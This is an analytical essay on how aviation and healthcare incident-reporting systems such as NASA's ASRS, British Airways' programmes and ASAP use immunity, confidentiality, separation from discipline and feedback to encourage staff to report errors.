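In his foreword to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), Reason estimated that around 10% of the actions that contribute to bad events are culpable, so staff could in principle report the great majority without fear. He attributed this figure to "general indications" from aviation organizations and gave no data. The share also depends heavily on where an organization draws the line.

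Two cases in the *Roadmap* show how limits on protection from punishment can undermine it. Alaska Airlines generally promised not to discipline staff who took part in an error investigation, but it made an exception for anyone whose "series of errors" showed a general lack of care. It defined a series as "anything over one", so an employee who honestly reported two slips could give managers grounds for discipline. The FAA's five-year condition creates a milder version of the same problem, since a pilot who has already used the waiver has less reason to report again.

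In New Zealand, the law made it an offence to endanger a flight through carelessness. The aviation regulator chose to act only against recklessness, meaning a conscious and unjustified risk. It doubted that pilots would trust this policy while the law still allowed stricter enforcement, and thought this distrust was why many of them hesitated to report.

### Do people report only to protect themselves?

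The 1976 version of the American waiver was much broader. If anyone reported an incident to NASA in time, the FAA waived disciplinary action against everybody involved and dropped its investigation. In 1979 FAA head Langhorne Bond proposed abolishing the waiver and keeping only reporters' anonymity. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980), a law journal article, discusses the dispute.

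Bond said that the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots over 1976 and 1977, and that the waiver had prevented another 116. He said at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file a report whenever they had done something that might be close to a violation. He also thought the FAA already knew about most of the problems in the reports.

John Burton, the congressman whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, examined the agency's claims that protecting people who reported had damaged enforcement. In about 28% of the halted enforcement cases, the FAA had failed to ask NASA within the 45 days allowed whether a report existed. In another 40%, he blamed the FAA's own equipment or procedures. A separate study found that only about 3% of the reports ASRS received each year concerned matters on which the FAA was pursuing enforcement.

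These figures are a good answer to Bond's complaint about enforcement, but they reveal little about why pilots file. The other 97% includes any pilot who filed just in case and whom the FAA never pursued. Many pilots surely file for protection. AOPA's lawyers recommend filing to "anyone who will listen", and Connell calls immunity a strong motive, though not the only one.

A better reply to Bond is that a self-interested report can still be honest. The FAA does not read the reports, and the waiver requires only that the pilot sent one in time, so a pilot gains nothing with the FAA by distorting the account. *Application of the Epidemiological Model in Studying Human Error in Aviation*, by Cheaney and Billings, describes the first 25,000 or so reports. More than 80% concerned errors by aircrew or controllers, and many reporters seemed eager to reveal their own mistakes. The quality was uneven,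 and some reports left out the conditions that had led to the error.

One of their examples came from a co-pilot whose captain had crossed a point on the descent several thousand feet too high, bringing the plane too close to another aircraft. The co-pilot had good reason to want the waiver, and blamed the captain for the flying error. But the co-pilot also wrote that they had left at five in the morning after getting up at half past two, and that "I should have 'bugged' him more about it." Analysts could use this to record fatigue, early scheduling and weak monitoring as causes, none of which the FAA would have learned from a radar trace.

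Self-interest probably has more effect on which events people report. More than a third of the unsafe events that analysts coded in the ASRS database between 1988 and early 1999 were failures to follow a clearance, a regulation or a procedure, the events for which a waiver is most useful. These failures may also be common. Either way, report counts are a poor guide to how often each kind of event happens, and *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* warns against treating voluntary reports as a representative sample.

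Bond eventually accepted a compromise, which is the source of most of today's conditions. The waiver now covers only the person who files, who must prove that they filed, and the FAA still completes its investigation. Reports to ASRS nevertheless rose from about 5,500 a year to 21,022 in 1988. Part of the reason may be that a colleague's report no longer protected anyone else. Eisenbraun expected several people to report the same incident as a result, which might keep the total at its past level, but he warned that some incidents might no longer be reported at all.

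### Denmark's new law

In 2000 the chairman of the Danish air traffic controllers' association went on prime-time television to describe what kept controllers from reporting. Parliament took up the matter and in 2001 passed a law creating a new aviation reporting system, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*. Controllers who report an event within 72 hours are immune from punishment, unless the event involves an accident, deliberate sabotage or negligence due to substance abuse. Reports to Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, rose from about 15 a year to 980 in the first year.

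The two totals cover different kinds of event. The 15 earlier reports were all about losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. Naviair received 40 to 50 reports of that kind in the first year of the new system, so reporting of these events roughly tripled. The other 930 or so reports described other kinds of event. They added a lot of information, but the 65-fold rise in total reports greatly overstates how much more willing controllers became to report the same event.

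Immunity was also only one of several changes made at about the same time. The law made it an offence to fail to report and an offence to breach a reporter's confidentiality, and it kept the reports from the press. Naviair wrote to every controller, held briefings to answer their worries, and let them file electronically. It set up a department with six investigators, who replied to each reporter on receiving the report and again after analysing it. We therefore can't tell from the Danish figures how much of the increase came from immunity, and the threat of punishment for not reporting could account for a good part of it.

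Comparing American controllers with pilots gives only weak evidence of whether immunity encourages reporting. In the first four years of ASRS, controllers filed about as many reports as pilots did, but in 1998 they reported only 647 of the 8,402 incidents that NASA added to its database. Connell's explanation is that controllers have less to gain from the immunity because they face different disciplinary measures. However, the government's dismissal of more than 11,000 striking controllers in 1981 may also have discouraged reporting.

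### When an organization breaks its promise

O'Leary and Chappell, whose advice Reason drew on, warned that even after many successful years, a single case of a reporter being disciplined because of a report could undermine trust and stop the flow of useful reports. This is plausible, since staff have little evidence about whether reporting is safe except what happens to their colleagues.

In the closest documented case, the FAA ran a scheme from 1968 to 1971 for reporting near misses between aircraft. It promised immunity to those who took part, then revoked it for everyone after about a year. The number of reports fell dramatically, and the FAA gave up the scheme because it was learning so little. This account comes from congressional testimony by John Winant, who chaired the ASRS advisory subcommittee and was arguing against Bond's plan. Pilots and controllers also had other grievances,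 including a belief that the FAA had manipulated or left out data they supplied.

*Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* describes how the FAA tried again in 1975, offering a limited waiver to people who reported and to others involved in the same incident. Few reports came in. NASA took over the following year with a similar waiver, so pilots and controllers no longer had to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them. The number of reports rose about tenfold.

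## Confidentiality and the removal of names

Indemnity can spare a pilot a fine, but it doesn't prevent colleagues from reading about her mistake or a lawyer from obtaining her report. Reason's second condition concerns who finds out that she wrote the report. Whoever collects it can keep her name secret, remove details that would identify her, or do both.

### Who knows the author

In an open system, such as the air safety reports at British Airways, reports include the author's name and managers can read them. According to O'Leary's *Should Reporting Programmes Talk to Each Other?*, the airline's Flight Operations department managed the system, and its database held the original reports, with the crews' names, and any action that followed.

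In a confidential system, the collector knows who wrote the report but hides the writer's identity from everyone else, whereas in an anonymous system even the collector doesn't know who wrote it. People often confuse the two terms, and ICAO's *How can a State implement an effective voluntary confidential reporting system?* notes that they differ.

A report can also move from one kind to another as the collector works on it:

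| Report | Who knows the author on arrival | During analysis | Once it is in the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Airways air safety report (open) | The airline | The airline | The airline |
| ASRS report (confidential) | NASA | NASA, until it returns the strip with the author's details | Nobody |
| Unsigned note in a box (anonymous) | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

### One report's path through ASRS

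Suppose the co-pilot who misheard 11,000 feet as 10,000 sends her report to NASA online. NASA stamps it with the date and time, and two analysts read it within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. They check that it doesn't describe an accident or a crime, since ASRS doesn't protect reports of either. They also look for any hazard that needs fixing at once. If the captain has reported the same event, they combine the two reports into one record.

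The analysts then choose which reports to study in full. About 7% of reports reach the online database, according to AOPA. If the analysts choose hers, one of them codes it by standard categories so that researchers can find it later. The analyst may also phone her, perhaps to ask whether another aircraft was transmitting on the frequency when she misheard the number.

In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, Reason described this call as a routine step in which NASA confirmed that it had received the report and removed the reporter's details. Analysts now call only when they need to clarify something, probably because of the number of reports. ASRS now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, about four times as many as in 1995, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

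Next, NASA removes everything that could identify the co-pilot and returns the strip with her name and address, after which nobody there can contact her about the report. A colleague checks the coding. NASA then adds the record to the database under a number it cannot trace back to her and destroys the paper and electronic originals. The report, which was confidential while the analysts worked on it, is now anonymous.

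Most reports now reach ASRS through airlines, after pilots and other staff file them in their employers' systems. In a September 2025 statement to the White House budget office, NASA estimated that airlines would forward about 107,000 of the 126,000 reports it expected ASRS to receive that year. NASA can destroy its copy of such a report, but the airline still has the original.

### What the analysts lose

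Reason wrote that complete removal of identities at national level means deleting the date, time, flight number and airline as well as people's names. Without these details, a researcher who finds the co-pilot's report in the database cannot look up the radar track, the weather or how many hours she had worked that week, and nobody can count how often one airline's crews make the same mistake. NASA's analysts can do some of this work, such as matching the two pilots' reports, before they delete the details, but nobody can do it afterwards.

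Deleting too much from a report would make it useless. According to NASA (2021), people with operational experience decide case by case what to remove, and they must protect the reporter while preserving the safety content. In 2023, for example, NASA sent Los Angeles airport a notice about the markings on one of its taxiways. An airport representative replied that staff would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge. NASA had to name the location so the airport could fix the markings, and so many pilots use that airport that naming it did not identify the reporter.

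Vague reports can limit what a regulator does. Several people used REPCON, Australia's confidential reporting scheme, to report that cabin crew on a long-haul roster were tired. The regulator replied that it could not assess how serious this was without specific examples of sleep times and of what had gone wrong. The reporters may never have supplied such examples, but if they had, the scheme might well have needed to remove them, because a record of one person's sleep on one trip could identify that person. The airline lengthened the crews' rest between flights anyway.

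### Should people be able to report anonymously?

O'Leary and Chappell had three objections to using anonymity to protect people who report, and Reason adopted them. Analysts cannot go back to the author with questions. Some managers will dismiss an unsigned report as the work of disaffected troublemakers. And in a small company it is almost impossible to guarantee that nobody will guess who wrote it.

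The first objection is the strongest, because people rarely know in advance which details an analyst will need. It has weakened since the 1990s, though, because a website can now give an anonymous reporter a case number and a password to check for questions from analysts. The second also has some merit. Managers who receive a notice from NASA don't know who wrote the original report either, but they know that an expert has read it and could have phoned the author. The third applies just as much to confidential reports once the collector shares the text, so it isn't a reason to prefer either system.

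The main argument for anonymity is that nobody can leak a name they don't have. New Zealand's confidential scheme, set up in 1988, failed after an analyst knowingly gave a reporter's name to the regulator (Sullivan, 2001). In *Drawing the Line*, a paper on aviation reporting in the Netherlands, Hudson accepts that anonymity probably solves the problem for people who fear a reprimand, but warns that it is open to mischief and that investigators can seldom find out more about what happened.

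There is little evidence on whether anonymity brings in more reports, or better ones. Even the case for confidentiality rests mostly on experience and argument. In the patient safety magazine PSQH, Dekker and Laursen cite a review of 58 studies of safety measures in several industries, which concluded that effects on organizational learning were almost impossible to demonstrate because so many other factors were at work. The Dutch operators' candour with the researcher who collected their diaries weakly suggests that confidentiality helps, but they already trusted their plant's reporting system, and people who don't trust theirs may behave differently.

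An organization can ask for names but also accept anonymous reports. It would gain reports from people who would otherwise have said nothing, but it would lose information if people who would have signed chose not to. Nobody can know in advance which group is larger, though the organization can count how many reports arrive without names and check whether analysts can use them.

### The confidential programme at British Airways

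British Airways kept its open system and added a confidential one. O'Leary explains that crews were happy to report technical or environmental problems under their own names but were more reluctant to report human error. The airline's voluntary questionnaire about the human side of events dates from 1992 according to Reason, or 1993 according to Hudson.

The senior manager of the Safety Services department signed an assurance on the front page of the questionnaire that the department would keep the answers confidential, that only his unit could see them, and that it would destroy the questionnaire as soon as it had processed the data. A pilot with a doctorate in cognitive psychology ran the programme separately from Flight Operations. His unit regularly told management about the issues pilots raised but took great care to detach them from the incidents they came from.

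The programme received 550 usable responses in its first year, so that many pilots were evidently willing to explain themselves to an office inside their own company. However, they had all already reported the event under their own names, and the airline knew what had happened and who had been flying. The questionnaire therefore added explanations but could not uncover events that crews had kept to themselves. We also cannot tell from this figure how much franker the pilots were than they would have been in the open report.

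The airline used another arrangement for the data that its aircraft record automatically. When the recordings showed a serious departure from normal flying, managers discussed it with representatives of the pilots' union. If necessary, a union representative then spoke to the crew and could ask them questions, but managers never learned the pilots' names.

### Identifying one person in a team of ten

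Removing a name protects people much less in a small group. Imagine a small airline with ten mechanics. One of them fits the wrong seal to a fuel pump, notices before the aircraft leaves and reports it. The collector deletes her name, the date and the aircraft's registration, and sends the head of maintenance this text:

"I was replacing a fuel pump on a night shift and fitted the wrong seal. I had not done the job since my training."

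Four of the ten mechanics work nights, two of those four are qualified to work on fuel systems, and one of those two replaces pumps every month. These three details look harmless on their own, but together they have let the head of maintenance work out who wrote the report.

If each detail in a report fits half of the group, and the details are unrelated, three or four are enough to identify one person among ten. Identifying one among 100,000 pilots would take about 17. The same report could therefore keep its author anonymous in a national database but identify her in her own workshop, where readers also know the rosters and everyone's experience.

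The collector could delete the references to the night shift and training from the report. If three of the ten mechanics are qualified on fuel systems, any of those three could then have written it. But the deletions would also remove the likely cause of the mistake, which is that the airline had an inexperienced mechanic doing an unfamiliar job at night. The head of maintenance would learn only that somebody fitted the wrong seal.

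ICAO acknowledges this problem in countries with small aviation industries, where only one airline may fly a certain type of aircraft and only one person may hold a certain job. It advises using confidential reports for problems with the system rather than for what individuals did. That protects people, but it would exclude many near misses that, like the one in the mechanic's report, involve both.

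REPCON staff remove the personal details from a report and send the new text to the reporter, who must approve it before it goes any further. This precaution makes sense because REPCON usually forwards the report to the organization named in it, often the reporter's employer, and the reporter knows better than an analyst which phrases a manager would recognise. A team collecting reports inside a company could also wait until it has several similar ones and describe them together, though that would be too slow for an urgent hazard.

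Sullivan, who managed CAIR, an earlier Australian scheme, thought the greatest concern was that organizations sometimes tried to find out who had sent in a report. The FAA states that nobody has breached the confidentiality of ASRS, the US system, while NASA has run it. That is impressive for a system that has handled more than two million reports, but it covers only leaks from ASRS, and a manager who recognises an employee in a published account has no reason to tell NASA.

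### Keeping reports out of court

Whoever collects the reports can keep a reporter's name from managers but may still have to give it to a judge. The surest protection is to destroy the original report, as NASA does. Until then, NASA relies on rules and promises. The FAA promises not to seek reports made to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and NASA promises not to release them to the FAA. According to NASA, two exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to government records, protect reporters' identities.

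The copies that airlines keep are more exposed. In *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*, NASA warned that worries about legal and financial liability can distort a company's internal investigations, even where staff have limited immunity. Reporters may withhold details of their own and others' mistakes, and the company may be tempted to suppress information that makes it look bad.

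In 2000, NASA and the US Department of Veterans Affairs agreed to build a reporting system for veterans' hospitals, modeled on ASRS. Connell explains in *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* that a federal statute (38 U.S.C. 5705) protects the department's data from legal discovery, the process by which each side in a lawsuit can demand documents from the other. She credits this protection with helping the model take hold in medicine, though she gives no figures for how many reports arrived. Because the protection does not depend on destroying anything, an organization can keep the details its analysts need, but staff have to trust that lawmakers and courts will leave the protection in place.

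International rules for investigating aviation accidents and incidents give weaker protection. They prohibit states from releasing witness statements or cockpit voice recordings for purposes other than the investigation, unless the judicial authorities decide that the benefits of disclosure outweigh the harm it may do to future investigations. A witness therefore cannot know when she speaks whether her statement will stay confidential.

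Prosecutors can also use reports that are meant to be public. Swiss accident investigators publish their findings, and in 2014 a prosecutor used one of their reports to charge an air traffic controller, according to SKYbrary. A district court acquitted the controller, but in 2018 a higher court in Zurich ruled that the controller had been negligent, and the controller appealed.

The best evidence that prosecution can deter people from reporting comes from the Netherlands. Moxon describes how, in 1998, a Delta Air Lines crew taking off from Amsterdam in poor visibility saw a Boeing 747 ahead and stopped in time. Prosecutors charged three controllers over this near miss, and a court convicted them in 2002. FlightGlobal reported in an editorial that controllers halved their reporting after the prosecution began in 2000. LVNL (2024), the Dutch air traffic control organization, writes that reports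 "tumbled" after the convictions, and calls this one of the only documented cases of its kind.

Neither source gives the number of reports, and they date the fall differently. LVNL was also campaigning for a change in the law, so it had a reason to stress the damage. The controllers may have feared prosecution in general rather than the use of their own reports as evidence. Still, a drop of about half is large, and no similar drop had appeared elsewhere in Europe by the time of the editorial.

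Dutch lawmakers and prosecutors responded by limiting prosecutions and the use of safety information. The state does not prosecute someone for an unintentional, non-negligent violation that it knows about only from a mandatory report. Prosecutors need an investigating judge's permission to obtain data from a company's internal safety investigation after such a report. Even when they can prosecute, they may not use a report as evidence against the person who wrote it.

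They may, however, use it as evidence against other people. A Dutch controller who describes a colleague's part in an incident could therefore help to convict that colleague, so a loyal controller has some reason to leave it out. LVNL says that there have been no prosecutions in commercial aviation for more than ten years and that its staff now report readily, but it does not say whether the number of reports has returned to its earlier level.

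## Keeping the people who collect reports apart from those who discipline

Reason's third condition, separation, reduces how much a reporter has to trust the person who receives the report. A pilot who reports a mistake to her manager has to trust him to keep it quiet and to disregard it when he next decides who becomes a captain. If she reports it to somebody with no say over her licence, job or pay, she only has to trust that person to keep her name confidential.

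Indemnity protects staff only as long as an organization that could still punish them chooses not to. When the FAA went back on its promise of immunity in its first near-miss scheme, pilots and controllers could do little except stop reporting. Staff do not need such a promise from a collector that has no disciplinary powers.

Separating the two groups encourages reporting only if staff believe they are separate. Langhorne Bond's 1979 plan to end the waiver would still have kept reporters' names from the FAA. Even so, the president of the 30,000-member Air Line Pilots Association predicted that nobody would describe an incident in detail and "then have the FAA build a case against him". Eisenbraun calls this a misunderstanding, because the FAA would never see the reports. The misunderstanding was still common at the congressional hearings a few weeks later, three years after NASA had taken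 over collecting the reports.

### How NASA came to collect the reports

In the early 1970s a task force of senior pilots advised the US transport secretary to set up a reporting programme, which they thought would have to hide reporters' names and perhaps protect them from punishment. The FAA opened a programme in spring 1975 that offered a limited waiver of punishment, but the reports went to the FAA itself. Most aviation organizations opposed the programme. A writer in AOPA's magazine compared pilots to citizens who won't help the police because the police might punish them for it. According to Eisenbraun, the FAA ran the programme for about a year "without result".

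The FAA then turned to NASA, a research agency that does not issue licences. Scientists at its Ames Research Center in California were already studying human error in flying. The FAA explained in the 1976 circular announcing the change that a third party would better protect reporters' anonymity and so increase the flow of information. NASA would receive and analyse the reports, while the FAA would grant the waivers and correct the defects the reports revealed. The FAA has since said more bluntly that its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program" (quoted in Wiles, *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, 2025).

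The aviation organizations still bargained before they agreed to recommend the system to their members. They had the FAA remove any mention of individual airlines and aircraft makes and models from the database. NASA also set up an advisory committee that included the industry, consumers and the FAA. Later, the regulation that bars the FAA from using the reports named NASA as the recipient, when it could have referred to any third party. Connell told AOPA that this wording helped build trust.

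ASRS opened on 15 April 1976 and received 1,464 reports in its first three months, 62% of them from pilots and other aircrew and 34% from air traffic control staff. Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976) noted in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1* that more than 99% included the reporter's name, and took this as a sign that people were not worried about NASA revealing who they were. Reporters also had a practical reason to identify themselves, since NASA needed an address to return the stamped strip that proved they had filed.

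The transfer of the reporting programme from the FAA to NASA is probably the best evidence that it matters who collects the reports. The waiver was much the same under both agencies, so it can't explain why the number of reports rose about tenfold. Other things also changed, including a firmer promise to hide names, the advisory committee and the support of the pilots' and controllers' organizations. But some of these changes depended on NASA's involvement, because the organizations had refused to support the programme while the FAA ran it.

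Reynard, who directed ASRS, thought a reporting system could conceivably succeed without waiving penalties, but considered a ban on using the reports against their authors essential. Separating collection from discipline makes such a ban much easier to trust, because the FAA can hardly misuse a report it never receives.

### One mistake, three arrangements

On a visit to British Airways in 2000, a retired airline captain collected the report of a crew who had been taxiing out for take-off. The controller asked whether they would be ready to depart from one point on the runway, and they said they could leave from another. When the controller accepted, the pilot at the controls took this as clearance to take off. The other pilot noticed too late to stop the plane crossing the holding point, where aircraft must wait before entering the runway. *A Long-Standing, Successful Aviation Safety Reporting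 System* (Duke, 2001) mentions no harm.

Suppose first that the crew had been American and had written to NASA. NASA's analysts would have known their names for a short time, but NASA could not have punished them. The FAA could have acted against the crew only if it had learned of the mistake some other way, such as from the controller.

NASA also could not have moved the holding point or changed the phrases controllers use. It can only alert the people who have that authority. Connell writes that ASRS does not monitor or demand corrective action and "works through the good offices of others". Connell thinks even a subtle impression of bias would make people less willing to report, so ASRS deliberately stays out of arguments about what to do.

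British Airways collected the report itself. By 2002 the airline's Safety Services department, rather than Flight Operations, ran both its open and its confidential reporting programmes. When Duke visited, Safety Services had about six analysts, including pilots, flight engineers and statisticians. They rated this event a medium risk, which meant a line department had to deal with it, usually the one with the authority to make the change. The manager of Air Traffic Services, for example, reviewed incidents involving air traffic control.

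Only the airline's policy kept the managers who read these open reports from disciplining the crew. By 2002, under the same policy, an employee who discovered a safety incident and did not report it would face full disciplinary action. Duke thought that pilots had a stronger incentive to report than the rules themselves, because the aircraft's recorder or an assertive co-pilot might expose them.

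If an open report suggested human error, Safety Services also sent the crew its confidential questionnaire. The airline could act on an open report immediately if the risk was high, but it acted on the confidential answers only once the analysts had established an issue, which could take many months (O'Leary, Macrae and Pidgeon, 2002, *Safety Data Collection in British Airways Flight Operations*). Part of this delay came from the purpose of the questionnaire, which was to find patterns across many events, and part came from keeping managers away from the details.

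The Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) brings together the organizations that can punish staff. American Airlines started the first ASAP in 1994, after one of its captains, Scott Griffith, urged it to. Airlines and unions valued ASRS but wanted information to reach the people running each airline sooner. Under an ASAP, the airline, the FAA and usually a union sign an agreement, and a committee drawn from all of them reviews each report. *Voluntary Reporting of Safety Information* (Sherry and Philbrick, 2003) describes how the program works.

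At an airline with an ASAP, the crew who crossed the holding point would report to the airline. The committee would check that they had reported in time and had not committed a crime or intentionally disregarded safety. Since the FAA's *AC 120-66C* (2020), committees have had discretion over late reports, whereas ASRS reporters have a fixed limit of ten days. The members then try to reach a consensus on what should happen to the crew and what the airline should change. The FAA's *AC 120-66B* (2002) defines consensus as the voluntary agreement of every member. Each member must find the decision acceptable but need not think it the best solution.

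The committee sends its recommendations for wider changes, such as a new procedure or different training, to the relevant department head at the airline. If the airline does not take corrective action that the FAA finds acceptable, the FAA will ordinarily end the programme. A report to an ASAP therefore puts far more pressure on the airline to act than a report to NASA does.

| Arrangement | Who can see the name | Who can punish | Who can order a fix |
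|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | NASA's analysts, until they return the strip | The FAA or the airline, if they learn of the event some other way | The FAA, airlines and airports; NASA can only alert them |
| British Airways, open report | Safety Services and managers | Managers, within the airline's policy | The line department responsible |
| British Airways, confidential questionnaire | A few analysts in Safety Services | Managers, but only for what they know from other sources | Line departments, once the analysts have found an issue |
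| ASAP | The airline's programme staff, and the committee if it needs to know | The FAA and the airline, though the committee tries to agree on any action | The airline, on the committee's recommendation and under pressure from the FAA |

Formally, an ASAP does not meet Reason's third condition, because the employer and the regulator both sit on the committee. Pilots have to rely instead on the signed agreement and on their union's part in each decision. By 2003 the FAA had accepted programmes for pilots at 25 airlines, a few of which also covered mechanics or dispatchers. At one carrier, pilots were filing about 50 reports a week.

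Sherry and Philbrick found that managers and union officials at American and United were satisfied with the programmes, but these were the people running them. Airline managers also estimated that pilots reported about half of reportable events. At one airline, every event reported to the ASAP was also reported to ASRS. Pilots there evidently saw no reason to stop using the independent collector, perhaps because its waiver would still protect them if the ASAP committee rejected their report.

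### When managers no longer received the reports

Dekker and Laursen (2007), in *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting*, followed an organization for two years as it changed who collected incident reports. The organization, which asked to remain anonymous, had 1,400 employees, 400 of them front-line operators. At first, operators reported incidents to their line managers, who mostly reminded them to watch out or gave them extra coaching. The same incidents then happened to other operators. About six months into the study, the organization let operators bypass their managers and report to a new safety staff of fellow operators, who were the only people able to connect a person with an incident.

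Dekker and Laursen interviewed staff before and after the change and read incident reports from both periods. Operators filed more reports after the change, and the reports were more relevant and detailed, though the study includes no figures.

Under the old system, operators confessed readily to their managers, partly because other people who dealt with their work would otherwise have reported them. Admitting an error quickly also spared them further questions and could keep the regulator from hearing about it. Managers benefited too, because they could reprimand the operator and close the case. But one operator admitted, "I didn't tell the truth about what took place." The manager had wrongly assumed that the incident had a single cause, which helped the operator keep to a version more favorable to front-line staff.

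Another reason for separation is that a manager who can punish staff may get plenty of reports but learn very little from them. Counting the reports would not reveal this problem. The manager may also prefer short reports, because fuller ones could lead back to his own decisions.

After the change, investigators wrote about why the operators' actions had made sense to them at the time, and remedies aimed at individuals became rare. Operators liked talking to a colleague who understood the job, and they could comment on a report before the safety staff published it. One said of these interviews, "I never had the feeling that I was accused of anything".

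The operators told Dekker and Laursen that they had become more willing to report mainly because they could "make a difference", with freedom from punishment second. But people who no longer fear punishment may not think to mention it, so the interviews do not show that the operators would have reported as willingly if their managers had still been reading the reports.

The study cannot isolate the effect of separation either, because the organization changed who received the reports, who knew the names, how investigators worked and how much say operators had at about the same time. Dekker and Laursen also had reason to hope that the change would succeed. They were closely involved with the new safety staff, and Laursen, an air traffic controller, had led the introduction of a confidential reporting system, though the article does not make clear whether this was in the same organization.

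French air traffic controllers spend six to twelve months away from the control room, investigating incidents in a special unit. Some of these units still struggled to involve their colleagues in investigations, according to another paper in *Investigation and Reporting of Accidents 2002*. The paper attributes this partly to the difficulty of accepting error and partly to fear of retribution and legal sanctions. Having colleagues investigate does not help much if somebody else can still punish the controller.

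### What independence costs

Separating collection from discipline takes away the collector's power to punish. The collector could still have the power to fix problems, but in most organizations the same managers hold both powers. A collector who is independent of them therefore has to persuade them to act, and usually knows less about their operation than they do.

The first ASRS alerts give some idea of how well persuasion can work. In the system's first three months, NASA sent the FAA and others 130 alerts about possible hazards and received 108 replies. In 70 cases, somebody had acted or was going to, although in 19 of those the work had started before the alert arrived. Some fixes were simple. For example, after reports of confusion about whether an artillery range in Kansas was in use, the local flight service station agreed to ask the control centre at the start of each day.

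Of the other replies, 15 found no problem that needed action. Another 12, about one reply in nine, stated that the information in the alert was insufficient, incomplete or apparently wrong. The replies do not show whether the analysts had misread the reports or the reporters had been mistaken, but a collector inside the organization could have checked more easily. NASA was also short of staff at the time. The contractor's seven analysts started work only in the last days of the quarter, and NASA had followed up only about 150 reports with the people who filed them.

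Three years later, Bond complained that much of the data from ASRS was nearly a year old and that nobody could verify it, whereas the FAA knew the sources of its own information. He added that the FAA's regional directors had learned nothing significant from ASRS. That is hard to believe, since the replies to the early alerts show 51 cases in which somebody had taken or promised new action. The FAA may have already known about some of those hazards without acting on them, but then the alerts were still useful.

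An independent collector can also run short of time. Dekker and Laursen point out that ASRS has limited resources for analysis, so it often does little more than pass individual stories to people who might face the same situation. Checking whether anyone made changes in response would be difficult and expensive, and is largely outside the system's remit.

Duke asked analysts at British Airways' Safety Services whether a minor problem that kept recurring would ever get as much attention as a serious one. They had struggled with this question, and had upgraded many repetitive low-risk events so that managers had to investigate them. This was an advantage over NASA, which can point out a pattern but can't require an airline to investigate it.

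Even when the collector is independent, someone else may set the terms for reporting. NASA could keep the FAA away from the reports but could not stop it from making people less willing to send them, because NASA had no say over the waiver. It treated the waiver as a matter between the FAA and the aviation community. When Bond decided to abolish it, the chairman of the ASRS advisory committee complained that the FAA had acted alone and ignored the committee's views.

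### The veterans' hospitals

NASA's reporting system for US veterans' hospitals grew out of a panel on patient safety. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs the hospitals, invited ASRS staff to join the panel in 1997 and then asked the ASRS director whether NASA could help build a medical version of ASRS. The two agencies agreed on one in 2000 and called it the Patient Safety Reporting System.

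The department employs its doctors and nurses, so it has power over their jobs and pay. If it had collected the reports itself, the system would have resembled the one at British Airways. NASA gave staff someone outside their employer to report to. In principle, reports could also lead to fixes more directly than under ASRS, because the department could change practice in its own hospitals without persuading a whole industry.

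A hospital reporting system needs analysts who understand medicine, just as ASRS needs people who have flown aircraft or controlled traffic. NASA brought useful expertise in human error and software for analysing reports, but judging whether a dose was unusual takes medical knowledge. The operators in Dekker and Laursen's study valued being interviewed by someone who knew their work, and nurses probably would too.

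In 2004, four years after the agreement, Connell wrote that the system was receiving reports and had already contributed to patient safety. She called it a proof of concept and expected it to complement the department's other safety measures. Her account contains no example of a hospital removing a hazard because of a report, so it shows that NASA could set up its model in medicine but not that hospitals learned much from it.

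## Feedback to the people who reported

Even a nurse who is sure she will not be punished for reporting may decide that it is a waste of time. Reason's fourth condition, feedback, addresses this doubt. He wrote in *Engineering a Safety Culture* that, apart from a lack of trust, few things stifle reporting more than "the perceived absence of any useful outcome". If the nurse never learns that the organization fixed the hazard she reported, it will look to her as if the organization did nothing.

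### Four kinds of feedback

People use the word "feedback" for at least four different messages:

| Feedback | Who receives it | Which reason for silence it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement that the report has arrived | The reporter | Doubt that anyone will read it |
| Outcome of the report: what the organization found and did | The reporter | Doubt that management will act |
| Lessons from one or more reports | Everyone who might face the same situation | The belief that an event wasn't worth reporting |
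| Alert about a hazard | Whoever can remove it | None directly, unless the reporter later hears about the fix |

Feedback doesn't reduce the extra work of reporting or the wish to forget the incident, though someone who got a useful answer last time may mind the work less. Naviair gave Danish controllers both kinds of personal reply.

### Alerts and Callback

NASA acknowledges an ASRS report by returning the stamped strip, which mainly eases the pilot's fear of the FAA. After that, nobody at NASA can tell the pilot what came of the report, because ASRS keeps reporters' identities secret. ASRS instead gives feedback through alerts and general lessons.

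When analysts spot a continuing hazard, such as a faulty navigation aid or a confusing procedure, they write to the organization that can deal with it. They send urgent warnings as Alert Bulletins and less urgent ones as For Your Information notices. In 2023 NASA sent a notice that pilots' and controllers' charts showed different directions for the circuit aircraft fly while waiting at a radio beacon. The FAA confirmed the discrepancy, told the control centre in Chicago and expected to have the charts corrected by 5 October. Another notice that year concerned taxi instructions at Charlotte, where the airport found that a controller had simply misdirected the crew.

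Organizations have become less likely to reply to NASA's alerts. NASA received 108 replies to its first 130 alerts, in 1976, and Reason reports a 65% response rate for 1994. According to an archived NASA briefing, the rate was between 24% and 36% in every year from 1999 to 2006. Manufacturers lowered the rate, which ranged from 32% to 82% without them. They may have worried that a written reply about a possible defect would be used in a lawsuit. Reply rates are only a rough guide to what the alerts achieved, because an airport can replace a sign without writing back, and some replies explain why nothing needs fixing.

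Very few reports lead to an alert. Over the ten years to 2023, NASA received about 928,000 reports and issued about 1,550 alerts, or roughly one alert for every 600 reports. The share of reports that contributed to an alert is somewhat higher than one in 600, because several people may describe the same hazard.

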